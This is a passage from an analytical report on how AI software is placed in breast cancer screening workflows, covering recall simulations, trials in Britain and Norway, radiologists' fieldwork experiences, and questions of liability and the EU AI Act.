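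The 31% saving also assumes that one person does each extra review. In Aberdeen two or three people did, which would reduce the saving to 25% or 19%. The software also couldn't read roughly one in ten exams, for instance because some didn't have the standard four images, so the benefits would be smaller across everyone screened.

Across the 17 workflows, recalls ranged from 12% fewer to 12% more, although the women, readers and software were the same in each. So the arrangement and the threshold can change the recall rate a lot even if radiologists read the same way as before.

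### Most second looks took less than 30 seconds

The live extra reading is one of the most detailed records of what people do with an AI-only flag. The software flagged 1,345 exams that had not led to recall, 12.4% of the total. Two or three readers looked at each flagged exam, with up to three suspicious areas outlined. They came from a pool of five, all with at least five years' experience, and were told to recall women even for subtle changes that might point to cancer. A colleague timed them with a stopwatch.

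| Time for the review | Exams | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 (63%) | 7 | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 (27%) | 19 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 (8%) | 19 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 (1%) | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 (1%) | 5 | 0 |

The reviewers dismissed 99% of the exams they reviewed in 30 seconds or less. The reasons they recorded for dismissing exams were mostly good, which suggests they were not careless. For 53.6% of the 1,290 women they did not recall, comparison with earlier mammograms showed no notable change. For another 30.2%, the marked area had benign features, and for 7.0%, Mia had marked calcium in a blood vessel. Mia did not compare exams with earlier ones, so the reviewers had information that it lacked.

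The Aberdeen reviewers gave "no lesion seen" as the reason for only 2.4% of their dismissals. So, whatever the reason for the dismissals in Stockholm, reviewers in Aberdeen nearly always saw what the software had marked and judged it harmless. They may sometimes have been wrong, since a slow-growing cancer can look much the same as it did three years earlier.

Reviewers spent no more than a minute on seven of the 11 cancers, so the signs can't have been very hard to recognise once someone pointed them out. Four of the 11 had already been through ordinary arbitration, so a human reader had probably suspected something and a colleague had overruled it. For these four women, the AI flag served more to support an earlier suspicion than to identify something new.

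A stricter threshold would have cut the number of flags for reviewers to examine from 1,345 to 896. The 449 flags removed had led to 10 of the 55 recalls and the detection of one of the 11 cancers.

### Would radiologists read the same way?

A simulation takes judgements that radiologists made under one arrangement and reuses them in another. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation assumes that changes in workload don't affect how well people read, and that it can't fully capture how people would respond to AI.

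The assumption may not hold. In the primary workflow, roughly three-quarters of exams would have only one human reader, and knowing that a colleague was unlikely to check the exam might change how carefully that reader works. At the Stockholm hospital that replaced one reader with AI, the remaining radiologists may have slowed down.

The second readers' work would change even more. They would see only exams that the AI or a colleague had found suspicious, so cancer would be several times as common as among the exams they actually read. They would probably flag more of those exams because of the prevalence effect, and automation bias could also sway them if they saw the AI's result.

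Simulations also can't reliably reuse past consensus decisions. The Stockholm radiologists gave more weight to a second colleague's flag than to the AI's. A simulation that replaces one of the two radiologists with AI but keeps the original consensus decision assumes that radiologists would give both flags the same weight.

Software may affect readers even when it shows them nothing. During the study, ordinary double reading in Aberdeen found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women with a recall rate of 4.5%, compared with 8.0 per 1,000 and 5.0% in earlier data from the same site. De Vries and colleagues suggest that longer waits after the pandemic may explain the rise in detection, but also that readers may have performed better because they knew about the study.

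These effects bias the results in different directions, so it's hard to say whether simulations are too optimistic overall. They are fairly good at predicting how many readings a rule removes and which known cancers would have fewer readers. The recall rates they predict are much less reliable. In a simulation by Lauritzen's team, recalls in the Danish Capital Region fell by 19%, and they fell by 20.5% when the region introduced AI. But the match may be luck, because the simulated software cleared and recalled women by itself, which the region never allowed, and recalls had been unusually high before AI was introduced.

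### AI-only flags in four settings

What happens to AI-only flags varies with when people see them, as expected if AI's place in the workflow determines how radiologists treat its suggestions. However, the flags themselves also differ between arrangements.

| Setting | When radiologists saw the flag | Flags (share of all exams) | Women recalled | Cancers per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, paired trial | At consensus | 1,886 (3.4%) | 86 (4.6%) | 10 |
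| Aberdeen, extra reading | After double reading | 1,345 (12.4%) | 55 (4.1%) | 8 |
| Germany, extra reading (Lehnen and colleagues) | At consensus, after double reading | 861 (5.6%) | 149 (17%) | 12 |
| Germany, delayed prompt (PRAIM) | Just after clearing the exam | 2,233 (0.9%) | 541 (24%) | 91 |

Radiologists in PRAIM, who saw prompts while they still had the exam open, recalled about 24% of the women whose exams triggered one, five or six times the share in Stockholm or Aberdeen. The timing may have made them more willing to act, but the German prompts were also more likely to be right, because the software was more selective. It rated only 1.5% of exams as highly suspicious, while the Aberdeen software flagged 14.6% of all exams, including those that readers had flagged too.

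The threshold could explain the whole gap. If the Aberdeen reviewers had seen flags for only 0.9% of exams, as often as the German radiologists saw prompts, they would have reviewed about 93 exams. Recalling 23 women from those 93 exams would have matched the share recalled in Germany. Nobody has published the scores of the 55 women the Aberdeen reviewers recalled, but it would not be surprising if 23 of them had scores among the 93 highest.

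The stricter threshold in Aberdeen offers a partial check. Flagging 8.2% of exams instead of 12.4% would have raised the share recalled only from 4.1% to 5.0%, still far below 24%. But even the stricter threshold would have been far looser than the German one.

The two extra readings show that the AI's place in the workflow doesn't alone determine how many women are recalled. Both took place after two people had finished reading, yet the German unit recalled 17% of the women and Aberdeen 4%. The German threshold was stricter, but the two units found similar numbers of cancers from the flags, so the German unit seems mainly to have accepted more false positives. Local habits about whom to recall could matter as much as when the flag appears.

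The definition of a flag also differs between the settings. In Stockholm, neither radiologist had flagged the exam. The Aberdeen figures include exams that a reader had flagged and an arbitrator had dismissed. A German prompt meant only that one radiologist had cleared the exam, and the other might have flagged it independently, which would make recall more likely. A study to isolate the effect of position would have to keep the software and threshold fixed and randomly assign each flag to appear either just after the first reading or later, at consensus.

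### Trials that could compare positions

Britain has started a trial that tests two places for AI in the screening workflow. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the EDITH trial will include 660,000 women at about 30 centres and randomly assign each clinic day to one of three arrangements. The first is ordinary double reading. In the second, AI replaces the second reader. In the third, AI sorts the exams first, then one expert reads those with a low score and two read those with a high score. These experts can see the AI's judgement. Disagreements go to arbitration, as does every exam with a very high score in the third arrangement.

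The trial started later than planned. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* announced a start in April 2025 with five AI systems, and the registry later listed May 2026. Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, reports that it opened in Cambridgeshire in November 2026. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) confirms that recruitment is under way.

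The researchers plan to compare each AI arrangement with double reading, looking for at least one extra cancer and accepting at most two extra recalls per 1,000 women. Recalls rose by 1.5 per 1,000 in Malmö and by 7 in Córdoba. They do not plan to test the two AI arrangements against each other, but the data would allow it. With about 220,000 women in each group, and detection and recall rates like those in Oberije's English centres, the estimated difference between the two would be accurate to within roughly half a cancer and just over one recall per 1,000 women. Similarities between women screened on the same day would make the estimate slightly less precise.

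Such a comparison would still mix several effects, because the third arrangement differs from the second in when AI comes in, what the experts see and how many of them read each exam. The software would be the same within each centre, which uses one randomly assigned product for both arrangements. EDITH will also record reader behaviour, including time on task, batch length and experience. During a short start-up period, two experts will read as usual while the AI may also analyse the exams, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026). This could let a centre estimate how many flags to expect before they affect anyone's care.

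Norway is testing whether it matters when radiologists see the AI result. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway* describes two randomised trials within the national programme, BreastScreen Norway, both using Transpara for triage. Radiologists see the AI result only at the consensus meeting in AIMS 1, but from the first reading in AIMS 2. Each trial has its own control group with ordinary double reading.

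If radiologists' worklists don't reveal the AI score, AIMS 1 comes close to providing the comparison that MASAI lacked, in which AI sorts the exams but radiologists don't know the score. BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening in Norway*, a copy of the registry entry, says that one radiologist reads exams scoring 1 to 7 and two read the rest, and that exams scoring above 9.8 go to consensus automatically.

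Older Norwegian exams suggest what the single readers will face. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, found that 73% of normal exams had AI scores of 1 to 7, but only 26 of 949 screen-detected cancers did. Seven of those 26 had been flagged by only one of the two radiologists, so a single reader would have missed about half of the seven, or three or four of the 949 cancers. Like any simulation, this estimate assumes that radiologists read the same way when they read alone. AIMS 1 can test that assumption because the AI also scores the control exams, with the results hidden until data collection ends. Researchers can then compare exams with the same score across the trial's groups.

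Comparing AIMS 1 with AIMS 2 will be harder because they take place in different regions and AIMS 2 also gives medium-risk exams a single reader. The AIMS 1 team began recruiting in November 2024 and hoped to reach its target of about 140,000 women during 2026. AIMS 2 is smaller, at about 40,000 women, and was planned to start in the first half of 2026. EDITH will recruit until late 2028, and its interval cancer results will take at least three more years.

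## Fieldwork and staff interviews: living with AI in the reading room

The EDITH trial will record how long readers take and how many exams they read in a row, but those records won't show why one radiologist studies the AI marks and another ignores them. Researchers have to watch radiologists work, or at least interview them, to learn that. A few have done so, mostly in Denmark and Stockholm.

### Five months with "Arthur"

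The fullest account comes from the anthropologist Perle Møhl (2026), in *At se kræft* ("Seeing Cancer"). She spent five months in a screening unit in the Danish Capital Region, starting about six months after it introduced Transpara. Radiologists there read low-scoring exams alone and the others in pairs. Møhl sat with them at their screens, asked about their judgements as they made them, and followed the training of new breast radiologists.

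The staff call the software "Arthur". Its marks appear most clearly on the last screen of each exam. Some radiologists told Møhl that they ignored the marks, and she saw them skip that screen. Others, perhaps especially the most experienced, worried that the marks were distracting but still spent extra time on them. They tried to work out what the software tends to miss or misread, and also questioned their own readings. In the University of Helsinki's *When AI meets radiologists*, her account in English, Møhl adds that time "is exactly what they have least of".

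A radiologist who skips the marks can't be misled by a wrong one, but also gets no help with the cancers the software marks correctly. AI still affects the work, because the score has already determined whether a colleague will read the exam too. Møhl doesn't say how many radiologists skipped the marks, and watching them can't show whether they found fewer cancers as a result. If the viewer logged who opened the last screen, the region could compare those logs with the cancers each radiologist found.

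The extra checking could reduce the time that AI saves. The region's published saving is in readings, not minutes. With a third fewer readings, the remaining ones would have to take 50% longer on average to cancel out the time saved. That seems unlikely, since some radiologists skipped the marks and average reading time barely changed in the Dutch eye-tracking experiment. The checking could plausibly cancel out part of the saving, but nobody appears to have measured this.

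Another Danish study describes similar behaviour more favourably. For *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices*, Galsgaard and Buch observed and interviewed staff at two hospitals in 2022 and 2023, including five breast screening radiologists. They conclude that people develop a new skill as they learn when to trust, question or override AI, so it does not simply dilute expertise. Møhl also saw radiologists learning this, but she stresses that it was tiring and that nobody wrote down what they learned.

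The agreement between the two studies is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Galsgaard and Buch very likely studied the same screening service. Only two AI systems were in full use in Danish radiology at the time. The people they interviewed also had decision-making roles, and Galsgaard works at the region's AI test centre, which may have made the findings more favourable.

### Paired views and earlier images

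Much of the checking that Møhl saw relied on information that the software did not use. Radiologists compare the two views of each breast to picture it in three dimensions. According to Møhl, the software analysed each image separately. If a cyst, a blood vessel and some ordinary tissue overlap in one view, they can look like a single growth, and the software may mark it. A radiologist who sees that the same structures are apart in the other view can dismiss the mark. Radiologists also compare the left breast with the right, because a difference between them can be a sign of disease.

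Earlier images help in a similar way. Møhl often saw radiologists scroll quickly through several years of images of the same breast. A lump that has looked the same for six years is less worrying than one that has appeared since the last exam. The software had no earlier images to compare. Vejborg listed the same limitation in February 2026, although the region had by then moved to a newer version.

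Kristensen, in *Do we know enough about AI in breast cancer screening?*, says the software also tends to wrongly mark surgical scars, implants, calcifications, blood vessels and lymph nodes. A radiologist can often explain these from the woman's history or the radiographer's notes. This fits reports from reviewers in Aberdeen, whose usual reason for dismissing an AI flag was that nothing notable had changed since the earlier mammograms.

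These are limits of particular products, and developers could remove them. Møhl says software could in principle use earlier images and combine the views, though she expects this to need much more computing power. Software that did this would give radiologists fewer obvious false alarms to dismiss. But they would also lose some of their best ways to catch its mistakes, because earlier images would no longer expose them.

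### Questioning a mark or dismissing it

The best-known study of why some radiologists carefully consider AI results and others dismiss them took place in an American teaching hospital. Lebovitz, Lifshitz Assaf and Levina (2022) began observing three of its departments in January 2019. Over ten months, they spent more than 500 hours with 40 radiologists and documented more than 1,000 cases. In all three departments, radiologists made their own judgement before viewing the AI result, which came without an explanation and usually differed from theirs.

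The chest radiologists, who were looking for small growths called nodules on lung CT scans, took these disagreements seriously. They zoomed in on the marked spot, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and checked earlier scans. One radiologist examined three marks on areas he had not flagged, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "engaged augmentation", in which experts question an AI claim, relate it to their own judgement and are willing to change their minds. They may still overrule the AI, but only after working out what it might have detected.

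The breast radiologists rarely did this. They opened the AI result as the hospital required, glanced at the marked areas and mostly moved on, which one described as "blowing it off". Each assessed more than 100 patients a day, spending less than three minutes on each. The software marked many areas they had already judged normal, and it did not show why it had marked one group of calcifications but not others that looked identical. After years of this, most thought the marks added nothing. A few made an exception for dense breasts, where the software could pick out tiny calcifications that are hard to see.

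Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference between departments. The chest radiologists thought the AI found things they would miss, they were under somewhat less time pressure, and a CT scan gives radiologists more ways to examine a marked spot than a mammogram does.

The study can't show which department made better decisions, because the researchers did not have the patients' long-term outcomes. A quick dismissal may be sound. For example, one breast radiologist ignored a mark because the mass had already been there on images from a couple of years before, which takes seconds to check. A radiologist who examines every mark carefully can still accept a wrong one. Lebovitz and colleagues warn that people who routinely change their minds to agree with the AI could reproduce its errors.

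The idea of engaged augmentation applies to European screening better than the finding that breast radiologists ignore AI. At the American hospital, the AI result differed from the radiologist's judgement in most cases. In the German PRAIM study, alerts were rare and radiologists accepted nearly half of them. People seem more willing to examine a warning that is rare and often right.

European programmes also give the AI result more formal weight. An American breast radiologist could ignore a mark without telling anyone. In Stockholm, an AI flag is enough to send the exam to a consensus discussion. In Denmark, the radiologist who reads a low-risk exam can't overrule the AI on their own, as Jensen and Bjerring point out from policy and press documents in *Between Theoretical and Empirical Ethics of Healthcare Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

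Such rules ensure that someone reviews a disagreement, but not that they review it carefully. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that people might engage more with an AI result if they had to explain why they overruled it. The Aberdeen reviewers recorded their reasons and still finished most reviews within 30 seconds. Without a comparison group that gave no reasons, it's impossible to say whether the requirement made them more careful.

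The Danish marks are closer to the American ones, because a radiologist can skip them without consequence. Some radiologists did skip them, but Møhl saw others in the same unit, using the same software, work out its typical errors, which resembles engaged augmentation. So the type of image and the software can't fully explain who engages.

### What trainees no longer read

Some of the experienced radiologists worried more about the next generation than about themselves. A breast radiologist learns what is normal by reading thousands of ordinary exams. As images passed across the screen, one radiologist remarked to Møhl how incredibly different breasts can be. A trainee who hasn't read enough ordinary exams can't easily tell a harmless oddity from a suspicious one.

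In the Danish unit, trainees may read an exam only as one of two human readers. Since the unit began using AI, this rule has limited them to exams the software rated intermediate or high risk.

Trainees still see plenty of healthy breasts. Vejborg reports that radiologists recalled 6.65% of the women in the intermediate and high-risk groups, so more than nine in ten of the exams open to trainees were normal. But trainees lose the most ordinary kind of normal exam, in which the software finds little to mark. They also get a distorted idea of how common cancer is. Based on the region's published figures, radiologists find a cancer in roughly one in 40 of the exams that trainees can read, compared with one in 120 of all exams and one in 3,800 of the low-risk ones.

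That could cause trouble once trainees qualify and gain seniority, when they may have to read the low-risk list alone without ever having read such exams beside a colleague. They might recall too many women at first, because they learned in training to expect cancer more often, or they might adjust quickly. Møhl did not follow anyone long enough to find out, and she says changes in expertise take much longer to appear than a single period of fieldwork lasts.

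The size of the problem depends on where a programme puts AI. The table shows how many exams would be open to trainees if every programme applied the Danish rule.

| Arrangement | Exams with two human readers |
|---|---|
| PRAIM, "normal" label and delayed prompt | All |
| AITIC, low-risk exams unread | 36% |
| Danish Capital Region, triage | 33% |
| MASAI, triage | 8% |
| Sankt Göran, reader replacement | None |

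A programme could avoid this by letting trainees read low-risk exams for practice, with no effect on the result. It could also use old exams with known outcomes, so that trainees find out at once whether they were right, which ordinary screening rarely allows. Either solution takes up time that AI was supposed to free, though much of it would be the trainees' own.

AI may also affect how many people want to train as radiologists. A breast radiologist in Milan writes in AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that residents increasingly ask whether specialising in breast imaging still makes sense. Møhl points out that if talk of AI replacing radiologists puts young doctors off, AI could worsen the shortage it was meant to relieve. Both sources describe a worry, and neither has figures on applications.

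### Preparing for a single reader in Stockholm

Before Capio Sankt Göran replaced one of its two readers with AI in 2023, Gerigoorian, Kloub and colleagues (2025) asked the staff what could go wrong. Their study, *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging*, drew on sessions of 30 to 40 minutes with ten employees: three breast radiologists, three radiographers, and four people responsible for finance, IT, operations and another AI project. It also drew on interviews with two outside experts, one in cybersecurity and machine learning and one in how people interact with computers. In the group sessions, people wrote down their ideas before discussing them so that they would not influence each other.

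The researchers identified 87 risks from the sessions and interviews, then reduced them to 23 by merging duplicates and dropping less relevant ones. A smaller group then proposed 51 remedies. The table shows the risks that most affect radiologists' work.

| Risk | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|
| The single radiologist misses a note about symptoms | Radiographers set a flag in the image archive that sends the exam to a special list |
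| Pressure on the single radiologist to catch AI mistakes | Regular staff meetings; sharing evidence of how well the AI performs |
| Automation bias | Training; checking how often each radiologist agrees with the AI |
| Junior radiologists get too little practice | "Shadow" readings that don't count towards the result; training programmes |
| The AI's performance declines | Regular checks of the AI scores; testing new versions before use |

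The risk of missed notes is easy to overlook because it doesn't depend on how well AI reads images. If a woman mentions a lump, the radiographer writes it down, and the radiologist may recall her even if the mammogram looks normal. The AI analyses only the images. Suppose a radiologist misses one note in 20. Two radiologists reading independently would both miss only one note in 400, so removing one of them makes the error 20 times as common. The archive flag is a sensible solution because it doesn't rely on the radiologist noticing the text, though a hurried radiographer could forget to set it.

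The pressure on the remaining radiologist is harder to relieve. At Sankt Göran, staff expected the single reader to feel solely responsible for catching the AI's mistakes. Danish radiologists told Møhl they felt similarly alone. When they were unsure, they were used to going back to the image and discussing it with a colleague, but the software gives a score and can't discuss it.

Some of this burden existed before AI. *The expert eye*, based on 12 weeks of fieldwork in a breast radiology department, found that radiologists examining recalled women already felt a strong obligation. Møhl has no observations from before AI, so her evidence that the loneliness was new comes from what the radiologists told her.

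The suggested remedy for pressure is to tell radiologists how well the AI performs. This should reassure them, but it also gives them a reason to trust the AI when they should not, so it may conflict with the remedy for automation bias. Trusting the AI could make them less careful even at Sankt Göran, where they don't see its result during the first reading.

Gerigoorian and colleagues recommend tracking how often each radiologist agrees with the AI. But a high rate is hard to interpret, because a radiologist who agrees with an accurate system is usually right. The check would be more useful on cases where the AI turned out to be wrong, such as missed cancers that appeared later. The first reading is blind, so the AI's answer can't influence it, and the consensus discussion is a better place to look for that influence.

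For the AI, they suggest tracking how its scores are distributed across all exams, and separately across exams a radiologist flagged, exams that led to recall and exams that led to a cancer diagnosis. If the share of high scores suddenly changes after the hospital buys a new mammography machine, for instance, somebody should investigate before the software's threshold sends too many or too few women to consensus. If cancers begin to receive lower scores, the AI may be getting worse at recognising them. This monitoring can detect a sudden change quickly, but a slow rise in missed cancers could take years to notice.

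The list of risks is useful to another hospital planning the same change, but it can't show how likely any of them is. The risks with the most remedies, including missed symptoms and pressure on the single reader, may just be the ones people had the most ideas for. The hospital also did not test whether the remedies work. The head of breast radiology, the lead researcher and an IT manager proposed them and kept only those they agreed would be effective and feasible. None of the radiographers took part in that step, although they would have to set the symptom flag and had said they felt left out of the preparations.

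### What the Stockholm radiologists said about using it

For *'Humans think outside the pixels'*, Engström and Viberg Johansson (2024) interviewed seven breast radiologists about using AI during the ScreenTrustCAD trial at Sankt Göran. *New study on radiologists' experiences of using AI to detect breast cancer*, a summary by Klingvall and Fernow (2024), reports that the radiologists were comfortable with the kind of output the AI produced, but that ambiguous or wrong results sometimes gave them more work. They saw the AI mainly as a safety net and a way to confirm their decisions, not as a way to discover anything new.

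The trial's results differ from the radiologists' impression, since AI alone flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists had missed. But the impression is understandable. The trial had about 1,900 AI-only flags, and two of the hospital's 11 radiologists discussed each one. If they shared the discussions equally, each radiologist took part in about 340 over more than a year, and only three or four of those led to a cancer diagnosis. A radiologist with that experience would remember the false alarms much better than the cancers. This may also help explain why the consensus radiologists dismissed AI-only flags so often.

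These interviews can't settle whether a single reader feels more pressure, because two radiologists still read every exam during the trial. The main public account of the period since then comes from Karin Dembrower, who heads the department. Nicholls's *One AI, one radiologist* reports that she told a conference that colleagues were sceptical at first, but that radiologists no longer have to work evenings and weekends to clear the queue. This improvement in their working lives may not be as large elsewhere, because reading screening exams is only part of the job. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* found that replacing one of two readers with AI would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload at Norwegian breast centres.

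These accounts depend partly on who gives them. Dembrower led the introduction of AI and has reason to present it as a success. Kristensen heard from Danish radiologists who approached her because they were worried about AI coming to their regions in 2025. They feared becoming quality controllers of the software without training or guidelines for the job. Jovanović, Vukićević and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia*, found radiologists there open to AI as long as humans supervise it. But Serbia is still exploring how to improve its programme, so these views, like the Danish radiologists' fears, are mostly expectations.

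A hospital could get a more balanced answer by surveying all its readers anonymously before it introduces AI and again a year or two later, then comparing their answers with how long they take to read exams and what they miss. Sankt Göran would have been a good place to do this because it had the same small team throughout. According to Nicholls, attention there is now shifting to whether AI could be the only first reader. That would relieve the single radiologist of the first reading but also remove the remaining routine exams that a junior radiologist could learn from.

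## Responsibility: what radiologists say, what the law says and how blame is assigned

When Sankt Göran prepared to replace one of its two readers with AI, nearly everyone Gerigoorian and colleagues asked about risks worried about who would be responsible for mistakes. Legal risks ranked second, behind patient safety. The suggested remedies were to consult lawyers, clarify responsibilities and work on national and European guidelines, so the hospital had no ready answer. There may be no single answer, because AI's place in the workflow determines who makes the last decision about a woman's exam and what that person knows.

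### What Swedish radiologists expected in 2021

For *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (2023), Högberg, Larsson and Lång surveyed the 105 members of the Swedish Society of Breast Imaging in late 2021, and 47 answered. Most respondents had more than ten years' experience in breast imaging, but nearly half had never used AI in their work. The ScreenTrustCAD trial was still enrolling women, and neither large Swedish trial had published results, so the answers mostly show what radiologists expected of AI before its routine use.

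Twenty-one of the 47 preferred to have AI replace one of the two human readers, and 14 preferred to keep both readers and add AI. Only six chose triage, which the Danish Capital Region introduced that autumn. Two wanted AI to read alone, and four did not want it at all.

The survey also asked how responsible each party would be for an assessment. If AI worked alongside radiologists, 31 respondents held the radiologist responsible to a high or somewhat high degree, but only six did if AI read alone. More respondents held the healthcare provider and the developer responsible when AI read alone than when it worked alongside radiologists. Many also held the AI system responsible (18 respondents in the first case and 23 in the second), although a woman can't claim compensation from software. One radiologist called the question of who takes responsibility "the most difficult part".

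Many exams now fall between those two cases. When a radiologist reads an exam alone because AI gave it a low score, the radiologist still makes the decision, but a colleague no longer checks it. The survey doesn't show whether radiologists would accept full responsibility for such an exam. In another survey, of the European Society of Radiology, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. *Radiologist burnout*, a review of stress in the profession, cites these figures.

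*Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2024), a second paper on the Swedish survey, reports that 25 of the 47 radiologists (53.2%) would trust AI assessments to a high or somewhat high degree. Another 18 were uncertain. Some said their trust depended on the product or on how difficult the exam was, and others wanted to test the software on their own images first.

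About two-thirds of respondents felt competent to judge whether an AI assessment was correct. But more than half of those who had used AI in screening said they had received little of the information they needed to review its accuracy, or weren't sure they had received it. Most respondents wanted to know what data the developers had trained the system on (77%) and what in the image had caused the score (75%). Only 36% thought information about the code or algorithms would help. The largest share, 83%, wanted to know how the system continues to learn after its introduction. This information may be of little practical use for now, because products that learn from daily use are still rare and fit poorly with certification rules.

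The radiologists disagreed about what certification should settle. One saw no need to study such details once a product was approved. Another pointed out that few radiologists understand the physics behind magnetic resonance images either. But AI supplies part of the judgement, while a scanner produces an image for the radiologist to judge, so a radiologist who trusts AI bears more responsibility than one who trusts a scanner.

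### One missed cancer in three arrangements

Suppose a woman gets a normal screening result and finds a lump 15 months later. A radiologist looks back at her screening images and can make out a small cancer. The table compares three ways this could have happened.

| | Low AI score, and one radiologist agreed | AI flag, dismissed at consensus | Low AI score, and nobody read the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
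| Where it could happen | Danish Capital Region | Sankt Göran, Stockholm | A programme that adopted Córdoba's AI strategy |
| Last decision about this woman | One radiologist | Two radiologists together | The software, with a threshold that people chose earlier |
| What the record could show | The score, the radiologist's judgement and perhaps the reading time | The score, the marked area, the decision and perhaps a reason | The score, the threshold and the software version |
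| What the radiologist could have known | The images, the score and that no colleague would read the exam | The images, the marked area and how rarely such flags lead to a cancer diagnosis | Nothing about this exam |

In the first case, a complaint would naturally start with the radiologist who cleared the woman. But missing this kind of cancer doesn't necessarily mean the radiologist was careless. Going by the Córdoba trial, a competent radiologist working alone would miss nearly half of the cancers in low-scoring exams. A second reader might have caught this one, but the programme removed the second reader when it chose the threshold for single reading. That choice may be right for women as a whole, but the record of this exam would show only the radiologist's mistake.

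The record could also make a normal way of working look negligent. Radiologists in PRAIM typically spent 16 seconds on an exam labelled "normal", which would sound careless after a missed cancer, although saving time on such exams is one purpose of the label. No log can show whether the radiologist would have cleared the woman without the label.

The same cancer could be missed where AI has replaced a reader, if neither the AI nor the remaining radiologist flags it. At Sankt Göran, that radiologist would have read the images without seeing the AI result, so nobody could claim that the radiologist had simply followed it.

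The second case is the hardest for radiologists to defend, because the AI mark shows where they should have looked. But at the time, it may have looked like hundreds of other marks that they had correctly dismissed. In the Stockholm trial, only about 10 in 1,000 AI-only flags led to a cancer diagnosis. One of the Swedish radiologists surveyed in 2021 thought colleagues would be in this position "all the time" because AI marks so much.

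A written reason, like those the Aberdeen reviewers recorded, would help here. If the reason is that nothing had changed since the earlier mammograms, another expert can compare the images and judge whether that was a fair reading. If the record contains only the AI mark and the word "normal", it's hard to tell a considered decision from a careless one. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep AI findings in their image archives permanently, so the mark may well still be there after everyone has forgotten why it was dismissed.

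A delayed prompt can produce a similar record for a single radiologist. In PRAIM, the software logged each alert that a radiologist saw and rejected.

In the third case, no radiologist made a decision about the woman. The last human decision was to set the threshold, perhaps years before her exam. The programme would have known that this would miss some cancers, since double reading in Córdoba found a cancer in about one in every 1,800 of the "unread" exams. The woman could complain about the policy or the software, but there would be no individual reading to examine. Staff at Sankt Göran listed a badly chosen threshold among the risks to patients and wanted national or European guidance on how to set it.

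### Fault and certification

To hold a radiologist liable, a patient must generally show harm, fault and a causal link between the radiologist's conduct and the harm, according to *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, which draws on Romanian practice. The details vary by country. Causation can be hard to prove in screening even when the radiologist clearly missed a cancer, because the woman has to show that an earlier diagnosis would have made a difference, and it may not have if the cancer was slow-growing.

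Certification affects the third case most. Under European law, software that helps to diagnose disease is a medical device, and its maker states its intended purpose. For most diagnostic software, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the product before it goes on sale. Transpara's certificate covers it only as an aid to a doctor. A programme that used it to leave exams unread would go beyond that purpose, which would make it harder to blame the maker.

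Single reading of low-scoring exams seems to fit the stated purpose better, since a doctor still reads each one. But a certificate can't show that the software works equally well with every clinic's machines, or that a given threshold suits the local population. The British programme had to recalibrate its software for that reason. A hospital that relied on the certificate and never checked its own results would have a weak defence if the software performed badly there.

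National rules can exclude some of these cases. The first and third could not arise in Germany as long as its programme requires two readers for every exam, but Italy's new recommendation leaves room for single reading.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, treats AI in medical devices that need independent certification as high-risk and places duties on both the provider, usually the maker, and the deployer. According to the definition quoted by VDE, a German technology association, a deployer is a person, authority or other body that uses an AI system "under its authority". In screening, the deployer would normally be the hospital or the region, not the individual radiologist.

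The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of the deployer, which here is the hospital. The hospital must follow the instructions for use, monitor how the system works, and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, the hospital must stop using the system and inform the authorities.

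That last duty affects radiologists who read alone. MASAI kept its least experienced radiologists off the single-reading list. If a hospital gave that list to an inexperienced radiologist without providing training or enough time, Article 26 would make it harder to treat a missed cancer as that radiologist's failure alone. Article 14 of the Act also requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and override the output.

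Article 26 doesn't explicitly require a person to check every result, so it would not by itself rule out unread exams. The duty to follow the instructions for use would probably rule them out if the instructions describe the software as an aid to a reader.

Hospitals must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for screening. The woman in the example found her lump after 15 months, and some interval cancers take longer to appear, so a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period could delete them before anyone had a reason to look at them. Keeping them at least until after the next screening round could solve this.

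The AI Act might not require anyone to tell women that AI was involved in their screening. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when high-risk systems help to make decisions about them, but only for systems on a separate list, which covers uses such as recruitment and credit checks. Staff at Sankt Göran suggested putting up information about AI in the waiting rooms. They also worried that radiographers would be unable to answer patients' difficult questions about it.

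None of these duties on deployers applies to screening software yet. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act so that the high-risk rules for medical devices apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption may not last long, because makers often update this kind of software, as Vara did during PRAIM. If a system is intended for use by public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design hasn't changed. That deadline should cover the Danish region, but it is less clear whether it covers a private hospital that screens women under a public contract.

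The rules could change again before 2028. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a December 2025 proposal to make the medical device rules the main framework for medical AI. For now, the AI Act's requirements remain directly applicable to medical devices, according to *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* by Team-NB, which represents the organisations that certify devices.

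### Claims against the software's maker

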